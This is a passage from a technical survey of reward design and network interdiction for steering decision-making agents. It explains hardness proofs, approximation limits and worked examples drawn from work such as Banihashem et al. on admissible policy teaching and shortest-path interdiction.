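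A designer who cannot commit to such threats has an easier calculation. Bollini and colleagues explain that *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires the contract to be optimal for the designer at every state and step, whatever happened before. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) computes such contracts by working backwards. At the last step, each state is an ordinary contract problem, solved with one linear program per action. The two parties' expected totals from that step then enter the same calculation one step earlier. The whole method takes one linear program for each combination of state, action and step, so the designer never has to search through whole policies.

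## Steering an agent away from bad actions at least cost

A designer may know which actions are unacceptable without having a particular policy in mind. The owner of a delivery robot, for example, may want it to keep off the grass but not care which path it takes. If the size of the penalties doesn't matter, the designer can deter every bad action by penalizing it heavily enough. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study a designer who wants to change the agent's rewards as little as possible, perhaps because changes cost money or because a large change would attract attention. They prove that finding the smallest change that works is NP-hard, even approximately.

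### What the designer has to guarantee

The agent starts with a reward function $\bar R(s,a)$, which the designer replaces with $R(s,a)$. The designer's cost is the L2 distance between the two,

$$\|R-\bar R\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{s,a} \big(R(s,a)-\bar R(s,a)\big)^2}.$$

Raising one reward by 3 and lowering another by 4 therefore costs 5. Unlike the budgets of the previous section, this measure counts penalties as well as bonuses, and it assigns a lower cost to many small changes than to a few large ones with the same total. Sixteen changes of 1 cost 4, while a single change of 16 costs 16.

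For each state, the designer has a list of permitted actions. A policy is admissible if it takes only permitted actions in the states it reaches. What it would do in other states does not matter. The score $\rho^{\pi,R}$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted total under $R$, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the scale of a single reward. Banihashem and colleagues assume that the agent may pick any deterministic policy whose score is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best. The designer must make sure that all of these are admissible:

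$$\min_R\; \|R-\bar R\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^{\pi,R} \le \max_{\pi'} \rho^{\pi',R} - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every inadmissible } \pi.$$

In the full version of the problem, the designer also cares how well the agent does under the original rewards. The designer minimizes the cost of the change minus $\lambda$ times the original score of the worst policy the agent might pick. With $\lambda = 0$, only the cost of the change matters.

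The margin $\varepsilon$ protects the designer against ties and small errors by the agent. It also ensures that a best scheme can be reached, whereas under pessimistic tie-breaking a designer can keep improving its scheme without ever reaching a best one. Because a bad policy is allowed to fall short by exactly $\varepsilon$, the limit of a series of workable schemes is itself workable. Banihashem and colleagues prove that a best reward function exists whenever at least one policy is admissible.

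### A separate price for every policy

If the designer names one target policy, the conditions that make it optimal are linear in the rewards. Minimizing the L2 cost subject to them is a convex optimization problem, which, as Gan and colleagues note, a computer can solve efficiently. Two details complicate matters for Banihashem and colleagues. Their margin applies to the scores of whole policies, and their target policy may leave some states unvisited. They therefore solve a convex program that requires, for every state $s$ the target policy $\pi$ visits and every other action $a$,

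$$Q(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon'(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the most the agent can earn after taking $a$ in $s$. The margin $\varepsilon'(s,a)$ is $\varepsilon$ divided by the smallest share of its discounted time that the agent might spend in $s$ if it switched to $a$ there. The resulting rewards always induce the target policy, and their cost exceeds the minimum by at most the L2 norm of the margins.

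A designer who only needs to rule out bad actions has many possible target policies. A reward function meets the requirement if at least one admissible policy beats every inadmissible policy by $\varepsilon$. For each admissible policy, the reward functions that make it do so form a convex region. The designer's feasible set is the union of these regions, similar to the union of polyhedra in a bilevel linear program, and each region has its own least-cost point. With 20 states and four of five actions permitted in each, there can be $4^{20}$ regions, or about a trillion.

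Banihashem and colleagues also study a surrogate problem, in which the designer chooses an admissible policy and then makes it the only one the agent would pick, apart from differences in unvisited states. The solution always satisfies the original requirement. However, the designer may pay to separate two permitted actions when either would have been acceptable. The extra cost is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\,|A|},$$

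where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive share of discounted time that any policy spends in a state. This bound can be loose. With 25 states, 4 actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a state where some policy spends only 1% of its time, it is 100.

### When actions do not affect the future

A large number of admissible policies does not by itself make the problem hard. If the agent's actions do not affect which state comes next, the designer can treat each state separately.

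Consider again the four actions worth 10, 9, 6 and 5 to the agent, now in an MDP with a single state, and suppose that actions 1 and 2 are unacceptable. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the least-cost change is as follows.

| Action | Original reward | New reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bad) | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 (bad) | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The cost is $\sqrt{4+1+9}$, or about 3.74. A bonus alone would have to raise action 3 to 11, at a cost of 5. Penalties alone would have to lower both bad actions to 5, at a cost of about 6.40.

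The new rewards come from a formula that Banihashem and colleagues prove optimal for the surrogate problem. Let $a^*$ be the permitted action with the highest original reward in state $s$, and let $\mu(s)$ be the share of discounted time that the agent spends there. The designer finds the threshold $x_s$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \max\big(\bar R(s,a) - x_s,\, 0\big) \;=\; x_s + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)} - \bar R(s,a^*).$$

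It then lowers every other reward above $x_s$ to $x_s$ and raises the reward for $a^*$ to $x_s + \varepsilon/\mu(s)$. The left side of the equation is the sum of the cuts, and the right side is the raise. In the example, the threshold is 8, and both sides equal 3.

To minimize cost, the designer should always induce the permitted action that already has the highest reward. The least-cost way to induce action 4 raises its reward to 8.67, at a total cost of 4.55. Swapping the new rewards of actions 3 and 4 would make the agent take action 3 instead and reduce the cost to 3.92, before any further adjustment. The same kind of swap lowers the cost of any scheme that induces a permitted action with a lower original reward.

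The gap must be larger in states the agent rarely visits, because a bad choice there barely lowers the score. If the agent spends 1% of its time in a state, the required gap with $\varepsilon = 1$ is 100. With twenty states and two permitted actions in each, there are over a million admissible policies, but the designer needs to calculate only twenty thresholds.

### No good guarantee in general

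When actions do affect the future, Banihashem and colleagues prove the following for the version with $\lambda = 0$. For every constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose minimum cost is at most some number $\xi$ from problems whose minimum cost is more than

$$\xi \cdot \sqrt{(|S|\,|A|)^{1-p}}.$$

Therefore, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within this factor of the minimum. The result holds for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ and any fixed discount factor between 0 and 1, and also for the surrogate problem.

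With 10 actions and $p = 0.1$, the factor is about 63 for 1,000 states and about 1,400 for a million. These numbers only give a sense of scale, because the theorem, like any hardness result, does not apply to a single MDP.

### A reduction from exact cover

The proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-complete problem. Given $3k$ items and a list of triples of items, the problem is to decide whether $k$ of the triples together contain every item exactly once. Suppose there are six items and the triples are A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6} and C = {3, 4, 5}. The answer is yes, because A and B together contain each item once. If D = {2, 4, 6} replaces B, the answer is no, because only A contains item 1, only C contains item 5 and only D contains item 6, so covering all six items would take three triples when only two are allowed.

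Banihashem and colleagues turn the list into an MDP in which the agent makes a single choice. The agent first lands at random in either a state that represents one of the items or an extra state, which I will call the checkpoint.

At an item's state, the agent can take a bad action or go to the state of any triple that contains the item. The permitted actions already yield a higher return than the bad one, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the difference is 0.9 less than the required margin. Every triple's state initially has reward 0. If the designer raises the reward at a triple's state to 1, the agent receives it one step later, so it adds 0.9 to the return from going there. This closes the gap for all three items in the triple.

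The checkpoint stops the designer from rewarding every triple. The bad action at the checkpoint leads to the state of a randomly chosen triple, so each reward at a triple's state makes that action more attractive. The permitted action beats the bad one by a large enough margin only if the rewards at the triples' states add up to at most $k$ plus a tiny allowance.

With triples A, B and C, the designer adds 1 at A and at B. This fixes every item's state, respects the limit of 2 and costs $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. With A, C and D, nothing so cheap works:

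- If the designer adds 1 at all three triples, the total is 3, and the lead at the checkpoint is 0.3 too small.
- If it adds two thirds at each, the total is 2, but the lead at every item's state is 0.3 too small.

The same dilemma arises whenever no exact cover exists. If the rewards at the triples' states add up to $k + \tfrac12$ or more, the designer has to repair the checkpoint. If they add up to less, at most $k$ of them can be close to 1. Those triples miss some item, and the designer has to repair that item's state.

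A single repair has a low cost, because the designer can close a gap of 0.3 for about 0.18 by spreading the change over three rewards. The construction therefore contains $N$ copies of the checkpoint and of every item's state, but only one state for each triple. If an exact cover exists, the same $k$ rewards work for all the copies, and the cost stays at $\sqrt k$. Otherwise, every copy needs a repair, and the total cost grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$. With 10,000 copies, adding 1 at A, C and D and repairing all the checkpoints costs about 18.

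As $N$ grows, nearly all the states are copies, so the ratio between the two costs grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}$. The constant $p$ accounts for the factors that depend on the numbers of items and triples. The square root comes from the L2 measure. If the cost were the sum of all changes instead, the same construction would give a factor of nearly $|S|\,|A|$.

The designer's problem is difficult because a reward at one triple's state influences the agent's choice in many earlier states, so the designer has to find a combination of these rewards that works for all those states. If actions do not affect the future, a reward does not influence choices in multiple states this way.

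### Searching among admissible policies

Banihashem and colleagues offer two practical methods. Both choose a target policy and then solve the convex program for it. The first, QGreedy, calculates how much the agent would lose, under its original rewards, by taking each permitted action once and acting optimally afterwards. It finds an admissible policy that minimizes the largest such loss. To do so, it repeatedly removes the state whose best permitted action has the largest loss, along with every action that might lead there, and keeps the best policy it finds.

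Write $\Delta_Q$ for QGreedy's largest sacrifice. With $\lambda = 0$, the cheapest way to induce an admissible policy costs at least $\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\Delta_Q$, while inducing QGreedy's policy costs at most

$$\sqrt{|S|}\,\Delta_Q + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}.$$

Apart from the second term, QGreedy is thus within a factor of $2\sqrt{|S|}/(1-\gamma)$ of the surrogate's optimum. This factor grows with the number of states about as fast as the one in the hardness theorem. With 1,000 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 632, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

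The second method is a local search called Constrain&Optimize. It begins with the admissible policy that has the highest original score and computes the cost of inducing it. It then goes through the states this policy visits, starting with those where the agent sacrifices the most. In each state, it bans the policy's current action, finds the best admissible policy that remains and computes the cost of inducing that policy. When a ban improves the designer's objective, the search adopts the new policy, keeps the ban and starts another round. It stops when no single ban helps. The result is never worse than the starting policy, but the search can miss an improvement that requires two bans at once.

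Banihashem and colleagues tested the methods on three small navigation problems with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The table gives the cost of the change minus the policy's original score, so lower is better.

| Problem | Best-scoring admissible policy | QGreedy | Constrain&Optimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
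| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff problem, the agent earns a reward of 20 at a goal and must stay away from the edge. The local search keeps its starting policy, a longer but safe route. Under QGreedy's policy, the agent moves back and forth between the first two states and never reaches the goal, because QGreedy does not account for the agent's performance.

The action-hacking problem has goals worth 50, 10 and 5, and the agent must not enter the one worth 50. The local search steered the agent to the goal worth 5, which cost less than steering it to the goal worth 10 because the designer mainly had to make up the difference between those two. In the third problem, the agent likes to walk on grass that the designer wants to preserve. The local search sent the agent to a different goal, which gave up some of the original score but cost less to induce.

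The values would have been 0.27, −2.04 and −9.54 if the designer had made the agent's original policy robustly optimal, including its bad actions. With the best method, ruling out the bad actions therefore cost the designer 1.32, 5.86 and 17.46. The experiments compare the local search only with simpler methods, so they don't show how close it came to the optimum. The local search also requires a table of all states and actions.

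### Listing the acceptable policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study a designer who lists the acceptable policies one by one and builds a reward function from scratch, at no cost. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that either finds a reward function that makes all the listed policies optimal from the start state and every other policy worse, or establishes that none exists.

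The value of a given policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so a linear program can require all the listed policies to have equal values. Comparing them with every unlisted policy would take too long, so the program compares them only with the "fringe", the unlisted policies that differ from a listed one in exactly one state. Each listed policy has at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ such neighbours.

These comparisons are enough because an agent can always get from a suboptimal policy to an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, improving the policy each time. If an unlisted policy were optimal, a series of improvements would lead to it from some listed policy and pass through the fringe. This is impossible because every policy in the fringe is worse than every listed policy. The optimal policies must therefore be on the list. Any series of improvements from an unlisted policy to one of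 them also passes through the fringe, so the unlisted policy must be worse than the listed ones too. The linear program maximizes the margin between the list and the fringe. If the largest possible margin is zero, no reward function works.

Some lists of policies have no suitable reward function. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts exactly the two policies that take different actions in the two states. If both are optimal, each action is optimal in each state, so the two policies that take the same action in both states are optimal as well. Abel and colleagues also tested random lists in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the lists had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the listed policies became more different from one another.

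A designer who only wants to ban actions can avoid this problem by setting the reward to 0 for every permitted action and −1 for every bad one. All admissible policies are then equally good, and all others are worse. The problem Banihashem and colleagues study is hard only because the designer also wants to stay close to the original rewards.

The two results also measure running time against different inputs. Abel and colleagues' algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of the list of policies it is given. For an MDP with 20 states and four permitted actions in each, a list of all admissible policies would have about a trillion entries, while a list of permitted actions would have only 80. Abel and colleagues also find that a variant of their problem, in which the designer may use only finitely many different reward values, is NP-hard.

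### One good outcome or all of them

Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Soto (2025) show in *Subset-Constrained Inverse Matroid Optimization* that a designer who will accept any good policy can have a harder task than one who wants all good policies to be optimal. In one of their examples, an agent picks a spanning tree with the highest total weight. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects every point of a network without forming a loop. The designer considers some links unacceptable and wants to change the weights as little as possible.

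If the cost is the sum of all the changes (the L1 cost), the problem is strongly NP-hard when the designer wants at least one optimal tree to avoid the bad links. Bérczi and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the Steiner tree problem, which asks for the links with the least total weight that connect certain points of a network, possibly through other points. But the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the designer wants every tree without bad links to be optimal, or wants those trees to be the only optimal ones. The first demand is weaker, but it is harder to meet at the least cost because the designer must also choose which tree to make optimal.

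The difficulty also depends on how cost is measured. Bérczi and colleagues solve all these versions in polynomial time when the cost is the size of the largest single change (the L∞ cost). For the weakest demand, the designer can raise the weight of every permitted link and lower the weight of every bad link by the same amount. The designer then needs to consider only one target, the heaviest tree without bad links.

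It is less clear whether a similar change of measure would help with MDPs. The hardness proof for admissible policies would no longer work, because repairing 10,000 copies of a state would count no more than repairing one. But the method for trees depends on exchanging one link for another, and MDP policies lack that structure.

Buchheim and Duer (2025), in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, find a related contrast for agents that solve linear programs. The designer adjusts parameters that affect the agent's objective and the right-hand sides of its constraints, and must determine whether any permitted setting makes a desired solution optimal. For programs whose constraints are equations in nonnegative variables, this problem can be solved in polynomial time if the designer specifies the value of every variable in the desired solution. It is NP-complete if the designer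 specifies only some of the values, even just one.

An MDP can be written as a program of this form, with a variable for how often the agent takes each action in each state. Specifying a policy determines all the variables, but banning actions only sets some of them to 0. Buchheim and Duer also show that, in some cases, the problem becomes tractable again if the number of unspecified variables is fixed. The surrogate problem for MDPs is also tractable when few choices remain open. If only ten states have two permitted actions and all the others have one, there are at most 1,024 admissible policies, and the designer can solve a convex program for each.

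## Forbidding options when the agent takes the next best one

Some designers cannot adjust an agent's rewards and can only rule options out, as when a city closes a road or an administrator revokes a permission. The agent then takes the best remaining option, and researchers call this interdiction. If the options form a plain list, the designer can get the agent to take a particular action by banning every action it likes better. The problem becomes hard when options overlap, because each ban then rules out some combinations and leaves others open.

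The standard model is a network. The agent takes the shortest route from a start to a goal, and the designer, who wants the journey to be as long as possible, may remove up to $k$ links. If $A$ is the set of links and $\ell(e)$ the length of link $e$, the designer solves

$$\max_{R \subseteq A,\; |R| \le k}\;\; \min_{\text{routes } P \text{ that avoid } R}\;\; \sum_{e \in P} \ell(e).$$

The agent's problem is easy because Dijkstra's algorithm finds a shortest route in polynomial time. Ties do not matter because all the agent's best routes have the same length. Ketkov and Prokopyev (2018), in *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*, name a 1955 RAND report on the Soviet railways as perhaps the earliest work of this kind. More recent applications include nuclear smuggling and border patrols.

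### Removing links one at a time

Suppose three links, of lengths 1, 2 and 3, lead from the start to a junction, and two links, of lengths 1 and 1.5, lead from the junction to the goal. A separate route from start to goal has length 10. The designer may remove two links.

| Links removed | Shortest remaining route |
|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Entry of length 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Exit of length 1 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
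| Entries of length 1 and 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Entry of length 1 and exit of length 1 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Both exits | 10 |

A designer who always removes the most damaging link removes the shortest entry, then the next entry, which leaves the agent with a route of length 4. Removing both exits would have forced the agent onto the separate route of length 10. The designer misses this because removing either exit alone gains little. Removing the exit of length 1.5 changes nothing by itself, but it adds 7.5 to the agent's route once the other exit is gone. If the separate route had length 1,000, this step-by-step method would still end at 4, so it cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum.

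Each step of the method is quick. Malik, Mittal and Gupta showed in *The k most vital arcs in the shortest path problem* (1989) that finding the single most damaging link takes no longer than running Dijkstra's algorithm. The designer could instead try every set of $k$ links. A network of 200 links has about 1.3 million sets of three but about $10^{27}$ sets of twenty. This search takes polynomial time for any fixed $k$, but not when $k$ is part of the input.

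### A reduction from vertex cover

Ball, Golden and Vohra proved in *Finding the most vital arcs in a network* (1989) that the problem is NP-hard when each link has its own removal cost and the designer has a budget. As with bonuses, one source of the difficulty is the knapsack problem. If the agent passes through a series of stages, each with a short link and a longer one that costs too much to remove, the designer has to choose which short links to remove within its budget.

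If every removal counts equally toward the designer's limit, this row becomes easy, because the designer removes the $k$ short links whose loss lengthens the journey most. For general networks, however, Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber proved in *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes* (1995) that the problem is NP-hard even when every link has length 1 and the designer may remove any $k$ of them.

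Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2008), in *On Short Paths Interdiction Problems*, give a short proof for networks with one-way links, starting from the vertex cover problem of finding $k$ points that touch every link. For a network with points $1, \dots, n$, they build a second network as follows:

- A main road leads from the start through stops $u_1, \dots, u_n$ to the goal. Each link between neighbouring stops has length 1, so the road has length $n-1$. All the other links in the construction have length 0.
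- Each point $i$ becomes a bridge, which is a link from $v_i$ to $w_i$. The agent can go from $u_i$ to $v_i$, and from $w_i$ back to $u_i$.
- Each link between points $i$ and $j$ of the original network, with $i < j$, becomes a link from $w_i$ to $v_j$.

The designer may remove only bridges. If points $i$ and $j$ share a link and both their bridges remain, the agent can leave the road at $u_i$, cross the two bridges and rejoin the road at $u_j$. This shortcut saves $j - i$. If the designer removes at least one bridge from every linked pair, no shortcut works. An agent that crosses bridge $i$ can then only return to $u_i$ or continue to some $v_j$ whose bridge is missing, where it is stuck. The designer can therefore force the agent to travel the full $n-1$ by removing $k$ bridges exactly when some set of $k$ points touches every link of the original network.

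For example, let the original network be a ring of four points with the links 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 1–4.

| Bridges removed | Shortcuts still open | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1–4 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 3–4 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | None | 3 |

Finally, Khachiyan and colleagues keep the designer from removing the other links by replacing each one with so many parallel copies that removing them all would never be worthwhile.

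Bazgan, Fluschnik and colleagues (2018), in *A More Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Finding the Most Vital Edges*, adapt the idea to two-way links of length 1. In their construction the shortest route has length 7, and it is NP-hard to decide whether $k$ removals can raise this to 9. Deciding whether they can raise it to 8 takes polynomial time, a result they credit to Baier and co-authors. For 8, the designer only needs to break every route of length 7. The links on these routes form a smaller network in which every forward route from start to goal has length 7, so the designer can look for the fewest links that disconnect start from goal, which is the minimum cut problem and has fast algorithms. To reach 9, the designer must also break every route of length 8, and the smaller network does not contain all of these.

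### Limits on approximation

Khachiyan and colleagues also prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than half the greatest achievable distance. In their simplest proof, the designer removes points instead of links. The proof uses networks whose points fall into three groups, with links only between different groups. Vertex cover, the problem of finding $k$ points that touch every link, is still NP-hard on these networks. All the points in a group connect to the same stop, so the main road has only three stops and a length of 2. If such $k$ points exist, removing them forces the agent to travel 2. If not, some shortcut always remains and the agent travels 1 or less. An algorithm with an approximation factor below 2 would distinguish the two cases. The same bound holds for removing links. The proof needs links of length 0. When all links have length 1,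 Bazgan and colleagues obtain a bound of about 4/3.

A designer might instead fix a target distance and look for the fewest removals that achieve it. Khachiyan and colleagues show that this minimum is NP-hard to approximate within any factor below $10\sqrt5 - 21$, or about 1.36. The bound comes from Dinur and Safra's theorem on vertex cover, which carries over because the minimum number of bridges to remove equals the size of the smallest cover.

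*Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems* (Lee, 2016) rules out approximation within any constant factor, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose some $k$ removals raise the shortest distance to $\ell$. For arbitrarily large $\ell$, it is NP-hard to find $k$ removals that raise it to more than a constant times $\sqrt{\ell}$, whether the designer removes points or one-way links. The problem remains hard even if the designer can make, say, ten times as many removals and accept a tenth of the distance.

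When lengths are positive whole numbers, a crude method removes fewer than $\ell$ times the minimum number of links. The designer picks any route shorter than $\ell$, removes all its links, and repeats until no such route remains. Each chosen route has fewer than $\ell$ links, and no two chosen routes share a link. Every successful scheme must remove at least one link from each of them. For removing points instead of links, Lee shows that the best known factor, $\ell/2$, is optimal up to a constant.

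### Lengthening links gradually

The problem becomes tractable if the designer can lengthen each link by any amount at a fixed price per unit. *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint* (Fulkerson and Harding, 1977) showed that this version is equivalent to minimum-cost flow, the problem of finding the cheapest way to ship goods through a network.

The shortest distance is a concave function of the link lengths. Each route's length is a sum of link lengths, and the shortest distance is the smallest of these sums. If the designer averages two ways of spending the budget, each route's length becomes the average of its lengths under the two schemes, so the new shortest distance is at least the average of the two old ones. A designer who improves its scheme in small steps therefore cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best scheme.

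The designer also doesn't have to compare routes one by one. Let $x_{uv}$ be the length added to the link from $u$ to $v$, $c_{uv}$ its price per unit, and $B$ the budget. The following linear program gives each point $v$ a label $\pi_v$, with $s$ for the start and $t$ for the goal:

$$\max_{\pi,\,x \ge 0}\; \pi_t - \pi_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_v - \pi_u \le \ell_{uv} + x_{uv} \;\text{ for every link}, \qquad \sum_{uv} c_{uv}x_{uv} \le B.$$

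Adding the inequalities along any route from $s$ to $t$ shows that $\pi_t - \pi_s$ is at most the route's length, and the best labels make this difference equal to the shortest distance.

In the network with the junction, suppose that lengthening a link by one unit uses one unit of the budget. The designer first lengthens the shortest entry from 1 to 2 and the shortest exit from 1 to 1.5, which uses 1.5 units and raises the shortest distance from 2 to 3.5. After that, the designer has to lengthen at least two links together, so each further unit of budget adds only half a unit of distance. A budget of 2 therefore gives a distance of 3.75. The returns from lengthening links never increase, whereas removing the second exit adds far more distance than removing the first.

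*An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (2026) contrasts this tractable case with the NP-hard one, in which the designer either interdicts a link or leaves it alone. Bazgan and colleagues point out that Fulkerson and Harding's result also covers a designer who lengthens links in whole steps by inserting extra points, so whole-number choices alone do not explain the difference. Each of those steps has its own price, but a designer who removes a link pays once for unlimited extra length. Paying half the price of removing a link achieves nothing, so the designer has to choose which links to pay for in full.

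### Separate budgets and simple networks

Removal is also tractable if the designer has a separate budget at each point of the network. Khachiyan and colleagues let the designer remove up to $k(v)$ of the links that leave each point $v$, and solve the problem with an extension of Dijkstra's algorithm. It works outwards from the goal. Write $W(v)$ for the greatest distance the designer can force from $v$ to the goal. A link from $v$ to $u$ offers the agent a journey of $\ell_{vu} + W(u)$. The designer removes the $k(v)$ links with the shortest journeys, so

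$$W(v) = \text{the } (k(v)+1)\text{-th smallest value of } \ell_{vu} + W(u).$$

Suppose the designer may remove one link at the start and one at the junction. At the junction it removes the exit of length 1, which leaves a distance of 1.5. The journeys using each of the four links from the start then have lengths 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 10, and removing the first link makes the shortest journey 3.5. If the designer could instead remove two links at the junction and none at the start, the shortest journey would be 10. Because the budget for each place is fixed, the designer never has to weigh a removal in one place against a removal in another, and one set of removals gives the greatest possible distance from every point at once.

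This method requires that no loop have a negative total length. If the agent can gain by going around a loop forever, breaking such loops with separate budgets is equivalent to solving mean payoff games. These lie in both NP and coNP, so they are unlikely to be NP-hard, but Khachiyan and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for them.

With a single budget, the problem's difficulty depends on the shape of the network. *The two player shortest path network interdiction problem* (Busam, Schäfer and Ruzika, 2020) studies networks built by repeatedly joining parts end to end or side by side. Even on these networks, the problem is NP-complete if removal costs differ, but the paper gives an algorithm that is fast when costs and lengths are small numbers. For each part and each share of the budget, the algorithm records the longest distance the designer can force. It adds the distances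 for parts joined end to end, takes the smaller distance for parts joined side by side, and compares all the ways to split the budget. On the junction network, it finds that spending both removals on the exits closes the junction and leaves only the route of length 10.

The problem is also tractable when the network's points represent intervals on a line and any two that overlap are linked. *Assistance and Interdiction Problems on Interval Graphs* (2021) gives an algorithm that finds the best points to remove in time proportional to $n^4$. If the designer can remove enough to cut the agent off from the goal completely, a minimum cut identifies what to remove, whatever the network's shape.

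### Banning actions in an MDP

A network of this kind is an MDP without chance events, in which the points are states, the links are actions and the lengths are negative rewards. Choosing $k$ actions to ban in an MDP is therefore also NP-hard, and the same limits on approximation apply. The problem is still easy if the designer has a separate allowance of bans in each state and the MDP has no cycles, even with chance events. The designer can work backwards from the last states, banning the actions in each state that are worth most to the agent, given the values already computed for later states.

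*Plan Interdiction Games* (2018) studies a defender who chooses security measures before an attacker plans. For attacks without chance events, the defender starts with a few attack plans and computes the best measures against them. It then uses planning software to find the attacker's response, adds that plan to the list, and repeats the process. For attackers who plan in an MDP, the defender learns a function that estimates what each initial situation is worth to the attacker. The defender's measures change only the initial situation, for example by making an action's preconditions false, so it does not have to solve the attacker's planning problem again for each set of measures. If the learned function is linear, an integer linear program finds the best measures.

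### An agent that does not replan

The results so far assume that the agent knows which links are missing and finds the best remaining route. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan, 2009) instead considers an agent that moves from point to point with fixed probabilities and does not react to the designer, like bank robbers who do not know where the roadblocks are. The designer places checkpoints on $B$ links to maximize the chance of catching the agent.

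Let $M$ be the matrix of the agent's transition probabilities and $a$ the distribution of its starting point. To account for a checkpoint that catches passers-by with probability $d$, the designer multiplies the corresponding entry of $M$ by $1-d$. With $\hat M$ for the resulting matrix, the probability of catching the agent before it reaches the goal $t$ is

$$J = 1 - \big(a\,(I-\hat M)^{-1}\big)_t.$$

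This problem is still NP-hard. Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan prove this for several agents by a reduction from set cover, the problem of choosing a few sets that together contain every item. Each item becomes an agent that walks through all the sets containing it. *Evader Interdiction and Collateral Damage* (Johnson and Gutfraind, 2011) extends the result to a single agent.

But the unreactive problem is much easier to approximate, because each new checkpoint catches only agents that the others would have missed. A checkpoint's contribution can therefore shrink but never grow as the designer adds others, a property called submodularity. In the junction network, suppose the agent takes the three entries with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 10%, and the separate route otherwise. At the junction, it takes the shorter exit 70% of the time. A checkpoint on the most popular entry catches the agent 60%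 of the time on its own, but adds only 18 percentage points if the shorter exit already has one.

Placing checkpoints one at a time now works well. By submodularity, at least one of the $B$ links in the best scheme would close at least $1/B$ of the gap between the current catch rate and the best one. After $B$ steps, the remaining gap is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac1B\right)^B < \frac1e$$

of the best catch rate, so the method achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the optimum. Johnson and Gutfraind prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better factor, assuming P differs from NP. In the example, the method picks the shorter exit and then the longer one. It catches the agent 90% of the time, which is the best that two checkpoints can do.

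If the agent sees these two checkpoints and replans, it takes the separate route and the designer never catches it. The 63% guarantee therefore depends on the agent not replanning. Replanning makes no difference only when the designer insists on certain capture, since every possible route must then have a checkpoint. Johnson and Gutfraind show that this version can be solved in polynomial time for a single agent.

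Mistaking a confused agent for a perfect planner can also lead a designer to forbid the wrong option. *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (Gutfraind, Hagberg and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which four routes cost the agent 8, 8, 8.01 and 9. Every route except the one costing 8.01 shares a link, so removing that link is the best choice against an agent that always finds the cheapest route. If the agent picks among the open routes at random, the same removal lowers its average cost from about 8.25 to 8.01, because it also closes the most expensive route. Removing a link used by only one of the cheapest routes would raise the average to about 8.34.

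The model uses a parameter $\lambda$ to cover the cases between random movement and perfect replanning. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent moves at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it follows the shortest route more closely. In the limit it replans perfectly, so the hardness results for shortest paths also apply to the general problem.

### Banning only what the agent has used

A designer may discover some of the agent's options only when the agent uses them. Ketkov and Prokopyev describe earlier work by Borrero and co-authors in which a designer blocks up to $k$ links in each round and watches the route the agent takes. If the agent always takes the shortest open route, a designer who blocks the $k$ most damaging links it knows of will reach the best scheme for the full network after finitely many rounds, and will know that it has.

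Suppose the designer knows nothing about the junction network at first and may block two links per round. In the first round the agent travels 2, using the shortest entry and the shortest exit. The designer blocks both, and the agent travels 3.5 by the next entry and the other exit. The designer now knows two entries and two exits, and blocking either pair would close every route it has seen. If it blocks the entries, the agent takes the third entry and travels 4. After that, only blocking both exits closes every known route, so the designer blocks them, and from the fourth round on the agent has to travel 10. But in each round the designer has to solve the NP-hard problem of finding the $k$ most damaging links.

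Ketkov and Prokopyev then consider an agent that anticipates this procedure. It may take a longer route now so that the designer learns less and chooses less effective links to block later. In their simulations, an agent that used a heuristic to plan ahead in this way consistently traveled a shorter total distance than one that always took the shortest open route. Finding the agent's best plan is NP-hard even with only two rounds and on networks where the designer's problem can be solved in polynomial time.

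## When the agent's own task is hard

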